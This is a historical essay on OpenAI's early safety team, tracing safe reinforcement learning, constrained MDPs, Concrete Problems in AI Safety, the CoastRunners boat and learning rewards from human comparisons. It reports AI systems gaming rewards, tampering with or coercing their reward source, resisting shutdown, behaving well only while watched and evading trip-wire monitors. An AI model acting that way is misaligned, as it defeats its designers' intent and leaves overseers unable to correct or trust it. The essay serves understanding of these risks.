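# OpenAI's early safety team, 2016 to 2019: safe reinforcement learning and alignment in one group

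## Safe reinforcement learning and alignment before 2016

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Between 2016 and 2019, its safety team brought together researchers from two traditions. One was safe reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to keep a machine within stated limits while it learns by trial and error. The other grew out of a fear that an AI system far more capable than people might pursue goals nobody intended, and so cause human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's future. Philosophers call such a threat an existential risk. Researchers in the second tradition came to call their technical problem alignment, which means making an AI system act as its users or designers intend.

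Before 2016, safe reinforcement learning and alignment had little to do with each other, apart from a shared use of the word "safety". To judge whether particular researchers in safe reinforcement learning later took on the fears of alignment researchers, we need some idea of how far apart the two fields started.

### A robot that learns by trial and error

In reinforcement learning (RL), a robot that carries parcels across a warehouse would be called the agent. At each moment, the warehouse is in some state (where the robot is, how fast it is moving, who is nearby), and the robot takes an action, such as turning or speeding up. It then receives a reward, a number that the designer's formula computes from what just happened. The formula might add points for a delivered parcel and subtract a few for each second of travel.

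Joshua Achiam, later a member of the OpenAI team, sets out the standard notation for RL in his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and in recent systems it is usually a neural network. The return is the total reward over a whole trip, with later rewards counting for less. It is the sum of γᵗrₜ over all steps, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is a number below 1. J(π) is the expected return, the average over many trips under policy π, and RL aims to find the policy with the highest J(π). States, actions, rewards, starting conditions and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next together make up a Markov decision process (MDP).

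Nobody tells the robot which actions are good. In the simplest method Achiam describes, the robot makes a batch of trips under its current policy, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to high returns more likely, and the cycle repeats. The robot may therefore learn that hitting a shelf is bad only by hitting one, which hardly matters in a simulator but does matter on a real warehouse floor. Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm in the process.

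### Putting a limit on harm

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) gives two reasons why the obvious remedy, penalising dangerous behaviour, works badly. First, a designer cannot calculate the right size of penalty from a safety requirement before running the algorithm. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too large may produce an agent that learns nothing. Second, even a penalty that yields safe behaviour at the end of training does not guarantee it during training.

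A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the harm in a separate account. Alongside the reward function it has one or more cost functions C₁, …, Cₘ, which score unsafe events, and a limit d_i for each. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write J_Ci(π) for the expected total of cost i under policy π, discounted in the same way as reward. The problem is then:

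maximize J(π), subject to J_Ci(π) ≤ d_i for every i.

Constrained RL means solving this problem by trial and error.

Suppose the warehouse robot has two routes. The fast one runs down an aisle where people work and has a return of 10 and a cost of 5. The slow one goes round the outside and has a return of 6 and no cost. The limit on expected cost is 1. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its expected return is 10p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 4p, and its expected cost is 5p, so p can be at most 0.2. The best policy takes the fast route on 20% of trips and has an expected return of 6.8.

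In the last three columns, a fixed penalty for each unit of cost replaces the limit. These columns show the return minus the total penalty.

| Policy | Expected return | Expected cost | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 0.8 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fast on 20% of trips | 6.8 | 1 | 6.3 | 6 | 5.8 |
| Always fast | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6 | 5 |

With a penalty below 0.8, the robot does best by always taking the fast route, at five times the permitted cost, and with a penalty above 0.8, it does best by never taking it. At exactly 0.8, every mixture of the two scores the same, so the penalty doesn't favor taking the fast route 20% of the time over taking it 90% of the time.

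The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why the difficulty is general. A penalty combines reward and cost into one number, and a problem with a single reward always has a deterministic best policy, whereas the best policy under a constraint may have to randomize. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy does equally well against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play prevents that opponent from gaining an advantage by changing tactics.

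Lagrangian methods avoid this by adjusting the penalty, raising it when cost is above the limit and lowering it when cost is below. In the warehouse, each fast trip exceeds the limit by 4 and each slow trip falls below it by 1, so the penalty holds steady only when the robot makes four slow trips for every fast one, which is the 20% policy again. The robot may swing between the two routes for some time before it reaches that policy.

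The limit in a CMDP applies to the average cost, so the robot in the example still incurs a cost of 5 on one trip in five. Few people would object if that cost stands for making someone step aside, but if it stands for the chance of running someone over, they might well want a different kind of limit. They might also ask why a machine should make such a choice at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* concedes that randomized behaviour raises awkward questions of accountability in applications such as self-driving cars. Without randomizing, the warehouse robot has to take the slow route every time, for a reward of only 6.

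### From telephone networks to broken machines

The mathematics of constraints was developed for purposes other than machine safety. The standard reference is *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) by Eitan Altman, a specialist in the control of communication networks. Altman considers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few lost messages and high throughput, and asks how to optimize one while keeping the others within bounds. His survey chapter, *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*, describes networks that guarantee each user a certain quality of service, such as a maximum delay, as long as the user keeps to an agreed volume of traffic. Altman showed that linear programming can find the best constrained policy for a system with a known model and finitely many states, and later researchers could use that result whatever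 their costs represented.

*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) explicitly addresses physical damage. All four authors worked at Siemens and wanted to use RL to run industrial plants without damaging them. Their test case was a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel means more power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming can damage the turbine. At each step the agent raises or lowers the fuel level by 0.05 or leaves it unchanged. The humming is then multiplied by twice the new fuel level, so it grows whenever the fuel level is above 0.5. The reward rises with fuel and falls with humming, and any step with a reward below −1 counts as fatal.

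This is hard because a state can yield a high reward when it is already too late to be sure of saving the turbine. Hans and colleagues call a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee escape from it. By the simulation's equations, an agent that starts from zero and adds fuel at every step reaches a fuel level of 0.9 with a reward of about 3.1, while the best sustainable policy averages 1.166. Even if the agent then cuts fuel as fast as it can, the cut comes too late to control the humming, and four steps later the reward is below −1.

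Their remedy has two parts. A safety function estimates the worst reward that would follow if the agent took a given action and then retreated. A backup policy carries out the retreat; it can be the plant's existing controller or one the agent learns from recorded operation. The agent explores outward from a safe starting point, trying only actions that the safety function rates as safe. In both of their experiments, it explored much of the state space without a fatal step and gathered enough data to learn a policy as good as the optimal one. These results came from a simulation with two variables, and they left high-dimensional systems and real plants to future work. Ray and colleagues later described this approach as one in which people label states safe or unsafe. That is a little unfair, since in the turbine experiment people set only the reward threshold and the agent had to work out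 which states were dangerous.

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) instead treat an agent as safe if it can get back. Most exploration algorithms assume that the agent can reach any state from any other, a property called ergodicity, so it can eventually recover from any mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter that crashes or a skier who drops into a valley without a lift. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore call a policy δ-safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can return to its starting point with probability at least δ.

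The definition requires a single plan that the agent can rely on to return. If the agent knows that there is a way back from some place, but not which of two paths it is, the definition counts going there as unsafe, even though a safe return exists in either case. Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel replace the condition with a stricter one that is tractable, so the agent may explore less than it safely could. Their algorithm first finds the best policy for returning home, then uses Altman's methods to solve a constrained MDP for the best exploration that keeps the return likely enough. The method handled grids of up to 50 by 100 cells, and in tests that included simulated Martian terrain it explored better than the classical algorithms.

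Ray and colleagues point out that making reversibility the test of safety rules out good irreversible actions, such as a robot welding two parts together, along with bad ones. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), in which a simulated rover crosses an unknown map, offers guarantees similar to those of the reversibility approach with less computation.

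By 2015 there was enough of this work to fill a long survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015). It sorts methods into those that change what the agent maximizes and those that change how it explores, for instance by giving it a teacher. García and Fernández see two drawbacks in constraints, which belong to the first group. The threshold is hard to choose, and constraints of this kind do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. They also point out that an agent with no prior knowledge has to visit a bad state before it can recognize it as bad, so some knowledge must come from outside.

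The survey covers damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or "external entities", and some of the work it reviews deals with financial danger. An earlier paper by the same two authors, *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, tests its algorithm on car parking, pole-balancing, helicopter hovering and running a business. Bystanders are mostly implicit in this literature, but the 2017 paper by Achiam and colleagues mentions them explicitly. It opens with a factory robot arm that might damage itself or the plant, or hurt people working nearby. The harms in all three papers are limited to the accident itself.

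### Superintelligence and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The best-known statement of the concern about alignment is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's central argument is that a system's intelligence places almost no restriction on its final goals, so a very capable system could have a trivial or harmful one, and that almost any final goal gives a capable system reason to stay switched on, keep its goals from being changed and acquire resources. A superintelligent system with a carelessly written goal would therefore have reason to resist correction and take what people need to live. His standard example is a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns the Earth into them.

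Bostrom also doubted in the book that anyone could write down a full list of rules for such a system, and he was more hopeful about methods by which it would work out what people want. He warned of a "treacherous turn", in which a system with bad goals might behave well while it was weak because misbehaving would get it shut down. Good behavior during testing would then be poor evidence of good behavior afterwards. The Siemens turbine could also look fine shortly before a disaster, but not because it was trying to pass a test.

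The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, had been working on such problems for longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its 2014 research agenda, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, posed mathematical questions about idealized reasoners, such as how an agent should make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about, and how it could trust a more capable successor. In *Corrigibility* (2015), a typical MIRI paper, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong imagine an agent with a shutdown button and look for a goal that would make it neither prevent the button from being pressed nor try to get it pressed. One candidate compensates the agent so that it expects to do equally well whether or not the button is pressed. *Corrigibility* shows that such an agent has no reason to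 keep the button working in any new machines it builds, and leaves the problem open.

Many machine learning researchers thought these concerns were premature. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Although Ng saw no urgency in existential risk, he had evidently helped to found the study of safe exploration. When Hans and colleagues looked for earlier work on exploring safely in dangerous environments, the only approach they credited was apprenticeship learning, in which the agent learns from a careful teacher, citing a paper by Pieter Abbeel and Ng.

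The two groups worried about different dangers and studied different systems. Safe RL researchers ran their algorithms on turbines and on grids small enough to check, and they could count the crashes. MIRI studied a machine that did not exist, and its work produced proofs and unsolved problems. Safe RL researchers published at machine learning conferences and in journals such as the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, where reviewers expected a theorem or an experiment. MIRI relied more on books, technical reports, workshops and online forums such as LessWrong, where a paper could rest on an argument about the distant future.

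Publications are weak evidence of what researchers privately believed, since a conference paper on gas turbines would not normally discuss human extinction. The two fields were also not completely separate. Both mainstream AI researchers and people worried about superintelligence signed a January 2015 open letter on making AI "robust and beneficial". Moldovan and Abbeel did their work on safe exploration at the University of California, Berkeley, in the same city as MIRI. Abbeel later supervised Achiam there, and when Achiam and colleagues explained in 2017 why safe exploration matters, they cited both Moldovan and Abbeel's paper and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which researchers at Google and OpenAI had published the year before.

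## 2016 to mid-2017: Concrete Problems in AI Safety and the first team members

In June 2016, six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which described five research problems related to accidents. The list included both safe exploration and the worries of alignment researchers. The paper defined an accident as harmful behavior that nobody intended and that comes from a badly chosen objective, a careless learning process or another mistake in building the system. About a year later, two of the six researchers made up OpenAI's whole safety team.

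Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was then at Google Brain, one of Google's research groups. He had a doctorate in physics from Princeton and had started in machine learning by working on speech recognition at Baidu. Chris Olah, also at Google Brain, had no degree and was known for his visualizations of what neural networks respond to. Dan Mané was the third author from Google Brain. Jacob Steinhardt, at Stanford, had published work on proving that a controlled system stays inside a given region, which was probably the closest any of the six had come to working on safe exploration. Paul Christiano was a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote a blog called *AI Control*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, supported his work on the paper, and he did a small part of that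 work at OpenAI. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had studied under Pieter Abbeel, who co-wrote the 2012 paper on exploring only states from which an agent can return. Schulman would leave OpenAI in 2024 to work on alignment at Anthropic.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues illustrate the problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office, and they sort them by where the mistake enters.

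The designer may have chosen the wrong objective. If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way, because the reward function doesn't account for the vase. Amodei and colleagues call this a negative side effect. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything in an office that a robot might break. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that the designer really wanted something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". This resembles constrained RL, except that nobody has specified the cost function.

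One proposal is to penalize every change to the room, compared with what would have happened if the robot had stood still. But standing still is not a safe baseline for a robot holding a heavy box. A spinning fan may also count as constant change or as none, depending on how the program represents the room. Another proposal is to penalize the robot's influence, using a measure called empowerment, which measures in bits how much the robot's actions can determine what happens next. But a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit, because the robot can only press it or not.

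In reward hacking, the robot meets the objective in a way that defeats its purpose. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one that earns reward for cleaning up messes can make more of them. If the designer notices that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and rewards the use of bleach, the robot can pour it down the drain. An agent might even tamper with whatever computes its reward. Amodei and colleagues warn that if a person supplies the reward, the agent would have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. One of their ten suggested defenses is a trip wire, a deliberate weakness that engineers watch so they can stop any agent that exploits it. They add that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trip wire and do less obvious harm elsewhere, which is very close to what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

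Scalable oversight is the problem of training an agent when people can evaluate how well it meets its objective, but it is impractical to do so often. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers and keep stray cellphones. It could ask everyone in the office about every object, but that would be too many questions to be practical. The main proposal is to let the agent see its true reward only occasionally and have it learn to predict the reward the rest of the time. It might discover that the answer to "is the room clean?" is a good substitute for a detailed inspection, and later that looking for visible dirt is an even easier one. Amodei and colleagues took much of this from an essay on Christiano's blog, and the team's 2017 experiments with human comparisons developed the same idea.

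Even with the right objective, learning can go wrong. Safe exploration is the problem of preventing dangerous experiments, such as a robot putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out mopping strategies. Robustness to distributional shift is the problem of handling conditions unlike those in training. A robot trained on factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash somebody's pet with soap. Such systems are often confident when they are wrong. Some of the six had seen this in speech recognizers, which did well on clean recordings and badly on noisy ones without any drop in confidence.

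The two fields supplied different parts of this list. Amodei and colleagues found a sizable literature on safe exploration and distributional shift but much less on side effects and reward hacking, and they called their own suggestions for the latter two problems preliminary. Some of the work they cited on those two problems came from people close to Bostrom and MIRI, such as Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Corrigibility*. A later critique, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), compares three of the five problems with real deployments and looks for what the original framework misses.

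### Safe exploration, and what the list left out

Amodei and colleagues call safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems, and they refer readers to two surveys, one of them by García and Fernández. They write that agents ordinarily explore by taking a random action some small fraction of the time, or by assuming that whatever they have not tried is good. Neither method accounts for danger. More sophisticated exploration could be worse, because an agent that follows a single bad plan for many steps may get into deeper trouble than one that acts at random.

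Engineers often avoid this problem by hand-coding safeguards, such as programming a helicopter to ignore its learned policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. Amodei and colleagues think a little general knowledge should help an agent a lot in avoiding dangerous actions. In their example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs hardly any prior knowledge to see which is safer.

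"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes six kinds of remedy. The first changes what the agent maximizes, so that rare disasters count for more. One paper it cites, by Aviv Tamar, Yonatan Glassner and Shie Mannor, trains a policy on conditional value at risk, which is the average return over some worst fraction of outcomes. Suppose a warehouse robot can take a fast route or a slow one. The fast route returns 10 on 95 trips in 100 and −100 on the other five, while the slow route always returns 4. The fast route has the better average, 4.5. Over the worst 5% of trips, however, it averages −100 against 4 for the slow route, so an agent trained on that measure takes the slow route. This addresses the worry that a limit on expected cost can still allow a terrible outcome if it is rare enough. In 2016 nobody had yet tried these methods with deep neural networks.

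An agent can also start from an expert's demonstrations, as in Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, and stray only a limited distance from them. It can explore in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, and then act more cautiously in the real world, though no simulator is perfect.

Bounded exploration lets the agent act freely wherever it could recover from even its worst action, as when a quadcopter is high above the ground. For this approach, Amodei and colleagues cite Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 paper and the later one in which a simulated rover crosses an unknown map. They also cite a method by Felix Berkenkamp, Andreas Krause and Angela Schoellig that scores safety and performance separately and keeps the safety score within limits with high probability. If engineers already have a policy they trust, they can instead permit any action from which that policy could recover, which is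 essentially what the Siemens group did with its turbine. The last remedy is for the agent to ask a person before doing anything risky. It may need to ask too often, or need answers faster than a person can give them. It must also be able to tell which actions are risky and have something safe to do while it waits.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* never mentions constrained MDPs or cites Altman. The closest method on this list is that of Berkenkamp and his co-authors. Achiam and colleagues brought constraints to deep RL the following year, and *Concrete Problems* had cited earlier work by two of them, Abbeel and Tamar, under safe exploration. The paper also proposed a suite of toy environments with many different pitfalls, regular enough for a clever agent to foresee, and the OpenAI team built something similar in 2019.

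Little of this was new to specialists in safe exploration. Amodei acknowledged this in August 2016 in a discussion for the Future of Life Institute (Conn, *Transcript*, 2016), saying that he and his coauthors had mainly wanted to summarize earlier work on the problem and connect it with recent advances.

### Writing for machine learning researchers

Amodei and colleagues distanced themselves from Bostrom. In their introduction, they cite *Superintelligence* as an example of a discussion built on extreme scenarios, which they argue are unnecessary and can make the discussion too speculative. They place MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford under the heading "Futurist Community" and describe MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the announcement on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical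 and speculative".

Machine learning researchers liked *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei told Conn that even Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term fears about AI, had praised the authors in the press as the right people asking the right questions. Amodei thought that sceptics like Etzioni had mostly objected to vagueness, and that the paper gave them problems a researcher could write a paper about. People worried about superintelligence approved too. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, welcomed the five problems as relevant to both near-term and long-term safety, though she had given the authors detailed feedback on a draft.

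Amodei had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking. In the same conversation, he said that the paper's problems lead to some of Bostrom's scenarios if the system is more powerful than people. He described his difference with those worried about long-term risk as "more tactical", because he wanted problems that researchers could test on existing systems.

Amodei explained the tactics more fully in July 2017, in Wiblin's *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He believed machine learning researchers largely thought AI safety was about machines rising up against their creators, or worried that talking about it would encourage that fear. So he looked for problems that already occurred on a small scale and could occur on a larger one. One was distributional shift, which had caused a scandal when Google's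 photo software, having seen too few dark-skinned people in training, labelled a Black person a gorilla. On a larger scale, engineers might train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most tasks, in a simulation and then release it into a world that differs in ways they did not foresee.

Amodei may have changed his emphasis partly because of his audience. When Conn asked why AI researchers avoided talking about the long term, he began with speech recognizers and said that the things likely to go wrong were often quite mundane. He spoke freely about AGI to 80,000 Hours, which was encouraging its readers to work on AI risk. His two accounts are compatible, but someone who read only the paper could not have guessed that its first author took the possibility of human extinction seriously.

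### The boat that went in circles

In December 2016 Amodei and Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, published *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, which described a real case of reward hacking. They had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People play it to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers had assumed the score would reflect good racing and had included the game in an internal benchmark.

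The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and keep knocking over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It scored, on average, 20% more than human players, even though it repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

The targets were meant to work as a shaping reward, which rewards steps toward a goal to make the goal easier to learn. DeepMind (2020) later used the boat to illustrate the known danger that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward assigns each state s a number Φ(s), such as the distance covered so far, and gives the agent γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Ignoring γ, these rewards add up to zero around any closed loop, because the boat loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. CoastRunners instead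 gave the full reward for the same targets every time they reappeared.

Constrained RL would not have helped much. A limit on collisions might have produced a boat that circled the lagoon without hitting other boats, but it would still have had no incentive to leave. Clark and Amodei suggested imitating human players, asking people to evaluate the agent's behavior, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. They saw problems with the last idea, because an agent trained on many racing games with little penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving it as equally minor where the stakes are higher. They thought a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough to stop the circling.

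The boat example is weak evidence of danger, because it happened in a video game and anyone who watched the agent play could see what was wrong. But the researchers had not set the game up to demonstrate reward hacking, and they had thought the score looked fine.

### Universe as a safety testbed

The researchers ran CoastRunners on Universe, a platform OpenAI had released on 5 December 2016. An agent in Universe used a computer much as a person does, by looking at the pixels on the screen and working a virtual keyboard and mouse. According to OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), the first release included 1,000 Flash games, 100 of them with reward functions, as well as Atari games and tasks in a web browser. Each Flash game stored its score differently, so OpenAI trained a neural network to read the score off the screen. OpenAI said it was aiming for a single agent that could carry its experience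 from one task to the next, which it described as a major step towards general intelligence.

Amodei saw a use for Universe in safety research. He told Wiblin that with a hundred racing games, one could train an agent on one, move it to another and study how it misbehaved. One could also give an agent a large space to explore and a wide range of actions. His slides for a January 2017 talk, *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe*, paired videos with three of the five problems: reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift. Moldovan and Abbeel had worked with small grids, whereas Universe offered hundreds of worlds that other people had built for other purposes, so any hazards in them had not been designed for safety research.

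Universe failed for a technical reason. In a typical RL experiment, the simulator pauses while the agent chooses an action. Universe games ran in real time, over a connection with varying delays. OpenAI measured an average reaction time of about 150 milliseconds over the public internet: 110 for the picture to arrive, 10 to compute an action and 30 for the action to take effect. That is faster than a person, and agents could handle easy games. One agent learned a sped-up version of Pong in an hour and scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people scored −11.

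But the many copies of the training algorithm had to run asynchronously, and Amodei told Wiblin that this was very hard to combine with machine learning, for reasons the researchers understood only later. By July 2017 OpenAI was giving Universe less attention and working on a synchronous replacement. The lag would also have complicated safety research, because when an agent drove badly in an unfamiliar game, the experimenter would have had to work out whether the new game or the lag was the cause.

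Some of the people who worked on Universe carried on with safety work. Tom Brown, who helped add games to it, joined Amodei and Christiano in the 2017 experiments on human preferences. Alex Ray, who worked on its infrastructure, was the first author of the 2019 benchmark for safe exploration.

### A team of two and a grant of $30 million

Amodei joined OpenAI in July 2016, a month after the paper came out. In a staff update that August, OpenAI introduced him first as a lead author of Deep Speech 2, the speech recognizer he had worked on at Baidu, and then as a co-author of *Concrete Problems*. A year later he told Wiblin that OpenAI had about 55 people and that the safety team was himself and Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. He also said that three or four people were doing technical work on safety, so the team probably had some help from outside. The TWIML AI podcast episode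 *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (November 2017) introduced him as team lead for safety research.

He said that most of his colleagues thought the issues were worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on them yet. When he and Christiano showed them the preference experiments, some were persuaded, while others saw ordinary machine learning with no clear connection to AGI.

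His requirements for new members may help explain how the two traditions came to share a team. He wanted very strong machine learning researchers with a deep interest in safety. He also wanted them to have a broad view of where AI was going, beyond thinking it would be good if self-driving cars didn't crash. He said this view could be totally different from his own and didn't have to involve AGI. A specialist in safe exploration could therefore have joined without believing in existential risk, so membership of the team is weak evidence of that belief.

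The money came from donors, and Amodei named the main ones as Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who gave through his foundation, Good Ventures. In March 2017, Good Ventures awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years (Good Ventures, *OpenAI — General Support*, 2017). The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that treated the risks of advanced AI as a priority, had recommended the grant. Its stated purpose was to provide general support and start a partnership. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Nine months earlier, Amodei and colleagues had thanked Karnofsky in *Concrete Problems* for helpful discussions.

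Good Ventures noted that most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing the state of the art. The grant gave Open Philanthropy a say in how OpenAI handled safety but did not reserve any money for Amodei's team.

### What Amodei and Christiano said about extinction

Amodei told Wiblin that he saw no reason in principle why a sufficiently powerful AGI could not destroy humanity if people handled safety badly enough. He disagreed with people at places like MIRI who, as he described them, thought this would happen by default or that avoiding it required solving an incredibly hard mathematical problem. He thought the possibility should be taken seriously "at the very least as a tail risk". He said there was perhaps a more than 50% chance that it would become clear how to make AGI safe as it drew nearer. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke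 usually comes from a barbecue. He also feared that someone might use a safe AGI for bad ends.

Amodei's account of the danger began with the state of research, whereas *Superintelligence* starts from what almost any very capable system would have reason to do. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary of a talk with him that same summer, he divides intelligence into predicting, acting on the predictions, and having complex goals. Researchers had put most of their effort into the first two, because tasks such as winning at Go have goals that are easy to specify. He wanted research on goals to catch up, because if AGI arrived while people were still beginners at specifying complicated goals, they might well get them wrong, and the sooner it arrived, the greater the risk.

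He also thought good safety research should be worth doing as machine learning, even for someone who did not care about the long term. He told Wiblin that if AGI turned out to work so differently that his research had no bearing on it, he would be fine with having done some machine learning instead. This view made it easy for people with quite different fears to work on the same problems.

There is less evidence of Christiano's views on extinction. When the paper came out, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, introduced it in OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016). They described preventing accidents as "ensuring that AI systems do what people actually want them to do", gave examples about ledges and dirty floors, and did not mention extinction. Christiano's blog and his grant from the Future of Life Institute suggest that he was thinking about much more powerful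 systems. Amodei credited him with doing as much as almost anyone to promote clear thinking about the problem and connect it to current AI. None of this shows how likely Christiano thought extinction was, or whether he shared Amodei's view that it was not the default.

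## 2017: learning a reward function from human comparisons

The boat in CoastRunners went in circles because its score left out what the researchers wanted. In June 2017, OpenAI's safety team published a way to train an agent without writing a reward function. People compare short video clips of the agent and pick the better clip in each pair, and a neural network learns from their choices what to reward. This approach, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous later, when OpenAI and others applied it to language models.

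*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method and its first tests. Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown worked at OpenAI. Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, which Legg had co-founded. Amodei told Wiblin that the collaboration came partly from a wish to get the two organizations working together. He thought conflict between them was less likely if their researchers knew each other. Brown soon left for Google Brain, which the conference version of the paper lists as his employer.

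The paper opens with the examples of robots that clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward function for such a robot has to be a formula over its sensor readings, and how to write one is unclear. Amodei gave Wiblin the example of a personal assistant, which should make its user's life easier without passing private information to the user's boss. He said that a programmer who tried to write all of that down would probably make a mistake, and that a simple formula would leave too much out.

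People could demonstrate the task instead, but few could demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape. They could also score everything the agent does, but a deep RL agent may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could practically watch.

Christiano and colleagues connect the difficulty to "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", and cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for that concern. They cite Bostrom more favorably than *Concrete Problems* does, but one reference in an introduction is weak evidence of what the six of them believed about extinction.

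Riad Akrour, Aaron Wilson and others had worked on learning from preferences several years earlier, mostly on small problems with hand-designed features. Christiano and colleagues wanted to find out whether the idea would work with deep neural networks, on tasks as hard as the ones other RL researchers were using.

### The training loop

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts, a reward model assigns a reward to each step, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the predicted reward. In the second, the program shows a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behavior. The person chooses the better clip, calls a tie, or clicks "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair. In the third, the reward model trains on the answers collected so far.

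The agent starts by acting at random, so the first clips mostly show flailing. As the policy improves, the clips show new behavior, and the person's answers train the reward model on situations that had not come up before. The program collects more comparisons at the start than later on.

Most of the people comparing clips were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Each task came with a sentence or two of guidance. For the Atari games, the contractors first played the game for five minutes.

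### From choices to rewards

The reward model is a neural network, written r̂, that takes what the agent observes and does at one step and outputs a number. Let R₁ be the sum of those numbers over the first clip and R₂ the sum over the second. The model's predicted probability that the person will prefer the first clip is:

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer the person actually chose:

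loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P(first preferred) + μ₂ ln P(second preferred)]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they chose the second, the values are swapped, and for a tie both are ½.

Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. Then exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. If they do prefer it, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and training slightly widens the gap between the two sums. If they prefer the second clip, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap with a push almost three times as strong. The person never has to identify the moment that made one clip better. The network has to learn, over thousands of comparisons, which observations and actions tend to appear in the preferred clips.

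This formula is called the Bradley-Terry model. Elo chess ratings use a version of it, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Here too, the prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. Since both clips have the same length, adding 5 to the reward of every step would not change any prediction, so Christiano and colleagues rescale the rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before the agent trains on them.

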